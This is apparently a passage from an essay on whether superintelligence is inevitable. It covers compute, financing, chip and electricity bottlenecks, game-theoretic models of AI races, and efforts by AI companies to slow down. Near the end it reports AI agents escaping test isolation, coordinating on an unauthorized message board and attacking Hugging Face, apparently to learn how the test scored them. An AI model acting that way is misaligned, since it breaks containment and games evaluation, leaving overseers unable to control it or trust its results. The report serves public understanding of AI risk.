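Developers can use more chips only if investors pay for them, factories make them and power stations supply the electricity to run them. If money, chips or electricity ran short, AI progress could stall without anyone choosing to stop it. Premise 1 of the argument for inevitability, that developers can obtain everything they need, would then be false, at least for a while.

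Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, examines how long the inputs to AI development can keep growing. The compute used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch found no single compelling reason for this to end before 2030. On that trend, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on hardware costing around $200 billion. Epoch thought growth was most likely to slow if investors lost confidence, governments regulated tightly, or chips or power ran short. It could also speed up if AI automated much of AI research.

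### Capital

In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented extra compute on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

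The comparison makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is, because the payments are spread over many years and some may never fall due. *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, counts $213.8 billion of commitments that can be terminated or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. But the total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion of additional compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

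The technology analyst Patience estimates that Anthropic must pay $70 billion over the next 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at the current rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised about $81 billion more when it went public in November. It could survive a year or two of disappointing sales, but it can't meet the later payments without much more growth.

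OpenAI is in a weaker position. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although the company says it is growing rapidly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

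Investors have become nervous and more selective about which AI companies they back, though they are still willing to put money into AI. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, and it was slightly lower still on December 4. An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, had already described growing "fear and exasperation" among the lenders behind the boom. Yet Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above their offer price on December 4.

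Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. The revenue figures support this for now. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but at that rate revenue would still grow more than fourfold in a year, compared with the threefold growth that Epoch's projections required.

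AI investment gets harder to finance later in the decade. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, discusses total AI investment of more than $10 trillion by 2030, and whether borrowing on that scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries. Companies now spend an estimated $800 billion a year on data centers. Total investment could reach $10 trillion only if lenders kept believing that AI would soon earn trillions.

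### Chips

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth showed no sign of slowing in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

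Chips are also getting better at the work developers most need. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measures how much work AI agents could do on the world's chips, allowing for memory and the connections between chips as well as raw arithmetic. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

Even so, customers want more than developers can supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days. Chips that are serving customers can't also be used for research, so a shortage forces developers to give up either some current revenue or some work on better models.

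New factories can't relieve a chip shortage quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. If chipmakers underestimate demand today, developers could be short of chips until about 2030.

Training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. Epoch estimated in *AI in 2030* that a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running. If the compute for the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity grows 2.3-fold, that share roughly doubles every year and would reach 100% after about five and a half years. No developer will have all the world's chips, so growth in training compute would have to slow before then.

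### Electricity

Power capacity takes the longest to build. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. Another tenfold increase by 2035 would take more electricity than all American homes and businesses buy today.

Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, reports that buyers of large gas turbines now commonly wait more than five years. High-voltage transformers, which connect power stations and data centers to the grid, have also recently taken five years or more to get. Of the 12 gigawatts of large data center campuses planned for 2026, only a third was under construction, and local opposition is blocking some sites. Horton warns that American AI could slow down "without anyone deciding it should" if companies don't invest much more in energy now.

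Some people in the energy industry think data centers can avoid the wait by building private networks of solar panels and batteries. Horton accepts that this could work for a 100-megawatt site, but argues that a site ten times larger would still need made-to-order transformers. Developers may not need sites that large, because they could use ten 100-megawatt sites instead, though this would be somewhat slower and more expensive. Epoch expects them to spread their biggest workloads over several data centers to reduce the demand for power in any one place.

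The power shortage will probably come too late to slow progress under the earliest forecasts. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast in its November update, it will run in data centers that already have power or soon will. If superintelligence takes until the 2040s, developers will face years of shortages first, but they will also have time to build more power stations.

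### Getting more from the same chips

A shortage matters less if developers need fewer chips for the same result. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

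Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in the prices that AI companies post. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by about half each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models write out far more reasoning before they answer. Both studies could be right, because Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can pass a fixed exam, whereas Zhu follows the whole market, where many customers pay for more reasoning. Zhu's figure also changes a lot when benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data are left out, so neither rate is precise.

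The 13-fold figure also covers only abilities that AI already has, and nobody has built superintelligence. The figure suggests that once one developer had built superintelligence, others could soon afford to do the same, but it can't be used to estimate what the first one would cost. Falling prices can even make it harder to raise money. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

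Anthropic's figures on its own training runs are better evidence of how much computation new levels of performance require. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with less than 10²⁶ operations, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. That amount of computation is less than five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, whereas Epoch's trend would have implied about 90 times.

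Anthropic's spending on compute did rise about 90-fold over those three years, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Most of the extra compute must have gone to customers and experiments rather than to larger final training runs. A cap on the size of those runs might therefore slow progress less than Epoch's trend suggests. A shortage of chips for experiments would be more serious, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

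### What a crash would stop

If the fall in share prices became a crash, and neither lenders nor shareholders would pay for new data centers, companies would cancel projects they hadn't started. These would include the two-thirds of campus capacity planned for 2026 that wasn't yet under construction.

The weakest suppliers would fail soon afterward. Many of them are "neoclouds," companies that borrow money to buy AI chips and rent them out. Patience notes that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest, yield around 15%. At that rate, a company that borrows $10 billion to buy chips pays $1.5 billion a year in interest, and newer chips will outclass the ones it bought within a few years. Other neoclouds are already struggling. Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing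 that is not yet in place.

After a crash, OpenAI and other loss-making developers would have to raise prices, cut research or find a rich buyer. Google, Microsoft and Meta could carry on, because they can pay for AI out of the profits from their other businesses. There would probably be fewer frontier developers, but it seems unlikely that all of them would disappear.

It wouldn't destroy what they had built, either. Installed chips would keep running under new owners, who could buy them cheaply from bankrupt companies. Researchers would still know how to train frontier models, and anyone could still download open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

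Governments might also provide funding. A $200 billion computing cluster would cost less than a quarter of annual U.S. defense spending. China's government could keep building too, though from a much smaller base.

A rough calculation suggests how much time a crash would cost. Suppose that training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and that better methods make it six times as effective, as Epoch estimated in *A Rosetta stone for AI benchmarks*. Effective compute then grows 27-fold a year. Now suppose a crash freezes training compute for three years, after which normal growth resumes:

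| During the three years | Yearly growth in effective compute | Progress made, in normal years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 27-fold | 3.0 | None |
| Compute frozen, methods improve as before | 6-fold | 1.6 | 1.4 years |
| Compute frozen, methods improve half as fast | 2.4-fold | 0.8 | 2.2 years |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.45. In that model, halving research compute slows progress by 27%.

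If training compute has been growing more slowly than 4.5-fold a year, as Anthropic's figures suggest, freezing it would delay progress by less time. The delay would be longer if investors withheld funding for a decade.

### How long earlier busts lasted

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fiber, far more than anyone needed, mostly with borrowed money. The boom collapsed in 2001. WorldCom's bankruptcy the following year was the largest in American history at the time, and the Nasdaq did not regain its March 2000 peak until 2015.

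The technology recovered much sooner than the investors did. In Europe, where mobile operators had paid more than €100 billion for licenses in 2000, third-generation networks arrived a year or two late. In the United States, home broadband spread from a few percent of adults in 2000 to almost half in 2007, with no pause after the crash, according to Pew Research Center surveys. The new owners of bankrupt networks could sell capacity cheaply, which helped services such as YouTube, founded in 2005.

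Britain's railway mania ended similarly. Railway shares lost more than half their value after 1845, but the network grew from about 2,400 miles that year to more than 6,000 in 1850, because companies finished many of the lines they had begun.

AI's own history is less encouraging for developers. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed on unfamiliar cases, and in 1987 the market for the computers built to run them collapsed. Investors didn't return to AI on a large scale until the 2010s. The difference seems to be that railways and the internet already worked when the money ran out, whereas expert systems had disappointed their buyers. Customers now pay one AI developer $17 billion a quarter and complain that they can't get enough, so a crash would probably resemble the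 dot-com crash of 2001 more than the collapse of 1987.

The telecoms comparison is too optimistic in one respect. Fiber laid in 1999 was still useful 20 years later, but AI chips are outdated within a few years. After a long slump, developers would inherit buildings and power connections but have to replace most of the chips.

A bust can also damage the suppliers that the next boom needs. American companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, as Horton recounts, but demand fell short. ABB, one of the largest makers of transformers, closed factories and laid off a tenth of the staff in that business. Its successors and rivals are now wary of expanding too fast, which is one reason for today's five-year waits. An AI crash would give them another reason to be cautious, and the recovery could be slow even after investors returned.

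### Weak links

Some economists expect a different limit, which would apply even with plenty of money and chips. In many kinds of production, the worst-performed task limits the value of all the others. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the formal version of this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones, whose growth model economists use to study recursive self-improvement, developed the idea further in 2011 and has since applied it to AI.

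A simple version shows why automating most of the economy might not transform it. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of all tasks and becomes *a* times as productive at them as people were, while people continue to do the rest as before. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), then:

output relative to before = 1 ÷ [s/a + (1 − s)]

If AI does 90% of tasks 1,000 times as productively as people did, output rises only 9.9-fold. Even infinitely productive AI could raise output only tenfold, because people would still do the last 10% at the old speed. Moving the displaced workers onto those tasks would raise this limit but not remove it.

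Jones and Christopher Tonetti built this into a growth model in 2026. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarizes their result as saying that automation produces explosive growth only if every weak link disappears. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a rival model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, AI learns from the data that production generates, which makes it better at the tasks it already does and lets it take over new ones. For a while, though, a few sectors can automate rapidly while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

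The dispute is therefore about whether any essential task will stay out of AI's reach. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), physical work is the most likely candidate. If compute grows without limit, people keep a permanent role only if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can never do. If compute is limited, some physical tasks may remain too expensive to automate.

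None of this would stop a developer from building superintelligence in a data center while people still laid bricks and cared for patients. The argument is mainly about AI's effect on the economy, but AI research also has weak links. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on its staff's real work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that topped its capability index. If people still had to do a tenth of AI research, the formula would limit the speed-up of that research to tenfold. That could delay superintelligence, but research accumulates even when it is slow, so the limit gives little reason to expect that superintelligence will never arrive.

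Weak links, the tasks that still need humans, could still stall progress by limiting investment. Investors are funding AI because they hope it will transform the economy, not just AI research. If weak links keep that transformation small for another decade, revenue may not grow fast enough to cover commitments like Anthropic's $895 billion. Developers would then have to reach superintelligence with the chips they could afford, or persuade a government to pay for more.

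## Whether racing is in each competitor's interest

Developers who can get enough money, chips and electricity must also want to continue. Premise 3 of the argument for inevitability is that building superintelligence is a dominant strategy, meaning that each company or state able to build it does better by building than by abstaining, whatever the others do. Racing is a dominant strategy only if the competitors think it is fairly safe, or if most of the damage would fall on somebody else.

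### Two games

People who think everyone is bound to race often compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the dilemma to the research institute's own work in the 1950s. In it, the police question two partners in crime separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whether or not the other talks. So both talk, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

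The stag hunt is a more hopeful game. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares goes hungry. Neither wants to give up on the stag if the other keeps hunting it, but either may do so for fear that the other will.

To see which game the AI race is, suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 and that a catastrophe, such as losing control of it, costs each of two rivals 400. If both hold back, they develop it slowly and safely and share the prize, getting 50 each. If both race and nothing goes wrong, they also get 50 each on average. A side that races alone gets the whole 100 if it avoids catastrophe, and the other side gets nothing. The chance of catastrophe is q if one side races and p if both do. The average payoffs are then:

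- racing alone: 100(1 − q) − 400q
- holding back alone: −400q
- both racing: 50(1 − p) − 400p

| Danger | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5%, p = 10% | 50 | 75 | 5 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| q = 20%, p = 25% | 50 | 0 | −62.5 | −80 | Stag hunt |
| q = 20%, p = 40% | 50 | 0 | −130 | −80 | Holding back is always best |

In the first row, each side does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (75 instead of 50) or races (5 instead of −20). Both therefore race and get 5 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had held back.

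In the second row, a side that races against a restrained rival gets nothing on average, so it would rather hold back and get 50. But if the rival races, racing too is less bad than holding back. In the third row, a second racer adds so much danger that a side should hold back even if its rival is racing. Competitors who believed this wouldn't need a treaty to hold back. Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the whole world avoids eating sand because hardly anyone would gain from it.

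Premise 3 is true only in the first row. A weaker version is true in both the first and second rows, where a competitor does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. That is enough to keep a race going, but in the second row each side would stop if it trusted the other to stop.

Nobody knows the real values of q and p, so competitors act on what they believe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, has sliders for readers to set their own chance of doom. If one competitor believes the values in the first row and its rival believes those in the second, the first will race whatever its rival does. The rival knows this and will race too, even though it considers the race ruinous, because racing (−62.5) is better for it than holding back (−80).

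The example assumes that rivals who hold back still get superintelligence in the end, which makes restraint more attractive. If they got nothing, racing against a restrained rival would be in a competitor's interest whenever q was below 20%, instead of only below 10%.

### What a second racer adds

The second and third rows differ only in how much danger the second racer adds. Conitzer (2026) builds a simpler game around this question in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* Starting recursive self-improvement gives a side a benefit of 1 but does expected damage r to both sides. If the damage from two projects adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4, but at r = 3/2 even a selfish player does better not to start. If a second project adds no danger, the game at r = 3/2 is a stag hunt.

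Conitzer compares this last case to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn it down, so a tenant whose housemate lights candles might as well light some too. This is an odd situation to end up in, since neither would light a candle if living there alone. Conitzer suggests that they got used to lighting tiny candles and carried on when the shops began selling only large ones. This plausibly describes the AI companies, which formed their habits while competing over much weaker systems.

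### How much safety competitors give up

A developer in a race can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

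A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, since a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

When every team picks its best safety level given what the others are doing, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

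| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With five evenly matched teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its own precautions will probably never matter, while dropping some of them might win it the race. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams drop precautions, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

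More surprisingly, teams that don't know whether they are strong or weak take moderate care, but the weak ones take bigger risks once they know their own capability. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a smaller lead chooses less safety. Its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

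Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team races, so their model explains how a race becomes dangerous once it has started but can't test premise 3. They also assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which can be far worse than losing.

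Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and small leads matter a lot (σ = 0.1 in the model). Then both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above that, each pauses even if the other races. If one state is well ahead, it may also happen that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

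Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that growing alarm since 2023 has made this more likely. The institute of one coauthor, Aguirre, has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but skeptics can put their own numbers into the formulas. The ratio of 1.6 is strikingly low for a catastrophe that might include human extinction.

### Uncertainty about who would win

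In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a number m for how decisive a race is. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, then:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) ÷ [e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)]

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If state 1 is ahead by 0.1, it has a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99% chance when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

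Whether it helps for rivals to know each other's capabilities also depends on decisiveness. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to race, while one that learns it is almost level has reason to sprint. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, openness is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," hoping the United States would give up competing. American officials could not check the claim, believed they were far behind, and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof of a small Soviet lead, and the Americans put a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built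 nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival sped up in response.

These are single cases chosen to fit the model, so they illustrate it more than they support it. Still, the AI race resembles the Sputnik case more than the others. Developers keep many methods secret, but they publish their benchmark scores, and the leaders are close together. Researchers have also become better at predicting how additional compute will improve performance, which probably makes the race more decisive.

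Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is even more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, because each side's own caution then protects it less. This probably applies to superintelligence, since the runner-up could still build one after losing.

### Playing more than once

Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other for cheating. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma in the first row many times for smaller stakes, for example by deciding whether to test each new generation of models before training the next. Each side holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A side that breaks the truce gains 25 in that round (75 instead of 50) and loses 45 in every later round (5 instead of 50). Each side does better on average by keeping the truce if, after each round, there is at least a 36% chance of another.

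Repetition stops encouraging cooperation if a side thinks the next round will be the last. A developer that expects its next model to win the race outright has no later punishment to fear. Repetition is therefore most useful early on, while nobody is sure how many rounds remain. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 workshop, recommended that the great powers start by cooperating on concrete, low-stakes issues to set a precedent for harder ones.

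A leader can also offer rewards. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement, because a side that cheats loses the other's contribution. But when the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the laggard is moderately far behind. The laggard's hostility toward the leader also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

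### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. He also argues that a dictator with that power could rule permanently.

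He also argues that a long lead helps with safety. Developers may need to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. A country with a two-year lead can "cash in" part of it to do this, but a two-month lead is too short. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this point, since in its model the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead.

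Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty against building superintelligence would hold. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. An agreement to have zero warheads would have been unstable, because the first side to cheat would have dominated the other. If a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, an agreement not to build it has the same weakness. He proposes that the United States get well ahead and then offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules.

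### The case against

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's assumptions for the sake of argument and reaches the opposite conclusion. If the first superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, rivals would see an American project as a threat to their survival. If they could spy on the project, they would keep up, and the United States would not get its lead. If they couldn't, they would have a reason to attack it before it was finished.

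Dominance would also require AI to improve extremely fast, and that is when developers would find it hardest to keep control. Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one, so winning the race could endanger the democracy it was meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma," in which each side only needs enough confidence that the other is holding back, so inspections don't have to be perfect.

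Grace argues that people can race without its being in their interest. In a 2023 essay in TIME, she writes that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She pictures a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that someone else might sprint anyway and would do it less carefully. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, and argues that seeing other cities do this is no reason to think the horses contain treasure.

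Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its operators intend, so it makes no difference whether well-meaning people build it first. In the payoff table, this puts q and p close to 100%, so racing alone, holding back alone and racing together each lead to a loss of nearly 400. A country could not save itself by holding back while a rival raced, so their argument supports stopping everyone.

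### What they disagree about

Both sides agree that a close race would be dangerous, so the dispute is mostly about three quantities.

Whether racing is in a competitor's interest depends most on the chance of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner thinks a careful leader could probably keep control, while Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it thought China's chance was 5%, it would hold back.

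The second is how much worse it is to lose than to win. The payoff table assumes that a side whose rival wins safely gets 0. If it expected oppression instead, it would need more trust before holding back. In the stag hunt in the second row, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is this likely to do the same:

| Payoff to the loser if its rival wins safely | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
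| 0 | 26% |
| −100 | 55% |
| −400 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 79% |

Katzke and Futerman are right that confidence can fall well short of certainty, but "far from perfect" inspections may not be enough for a government that fears conquest as much as extinction. It is uncertain how much a government should fear conquest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures protecting nuclear weapons. Others think spies would soon wipe out any lead. If they are right, losing the race would be less harmful and the case for racing is weaker.

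The third is the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead of about two years, but Chinese developers are only some months behind. Racing harder would lengthen the lead only if China didn't speed up in response. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that China probably would, because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal American methods unless the companies greatly improved their security. His argument is strongest for a country with a long, secure lead, which the United States doesn't have.

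### What companies count

The argument so far assumes that each competitor would bear the full harm of a catastrophe. Grace notes that a player's payoffs can differ from society's, and that investors and researchers seeking fame and fortune may care much more than the public about which company wins.

Suppose two companies face the danger in the second row, but each counts a catastrophe as a loss of only 100 because most of the harm would fall on other people. A company then gets 60 if it races alone, still gets 50 if both hold back, and gets 12.5 if both race and −20 if it holds back alone. These payoffs turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to race at a level of danger where a government that counted all the harm would not. This is less true of extinction, which would kill the shareholders too, unless they think the danger is small or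 too distant to worry about.

Governments may also count too little of the harm. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every few years may put short-term gains ahead of its country's long-term interests. But a government that did count all of the harm could change its companies' incentives by penalizing racing. In this example, a penalty of just over 10 would turn the companies' prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, and one of more than 32.5 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other company did.

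## Whether AI companies can slow down together

AI companies could try to reach an agreement among themselves, without waiting for a government to change their incentives, if each would slow down as long as it trusted the others to do the same.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. No leading developer stopped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, so a promise to wait might not have changed its plans much.

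Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 "made little sense." Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thinks using them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The companies have also weakened several promises they made on their own. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to controlling superintelligence, then dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It replaced this with a looser policy in February 2026 because it thought that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. OpenAI had already said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards.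 A company whose caution depends on its rivals' caution is treating the race as a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate too.

### The September proposal

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test scored the agents. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and reached real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

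On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei also agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

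That plan came out on September 12. Amodei gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. The attack caused little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

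1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without adequate checks.
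3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei calls this "pacing" rather than a halt because companies would still train new models. He thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from.

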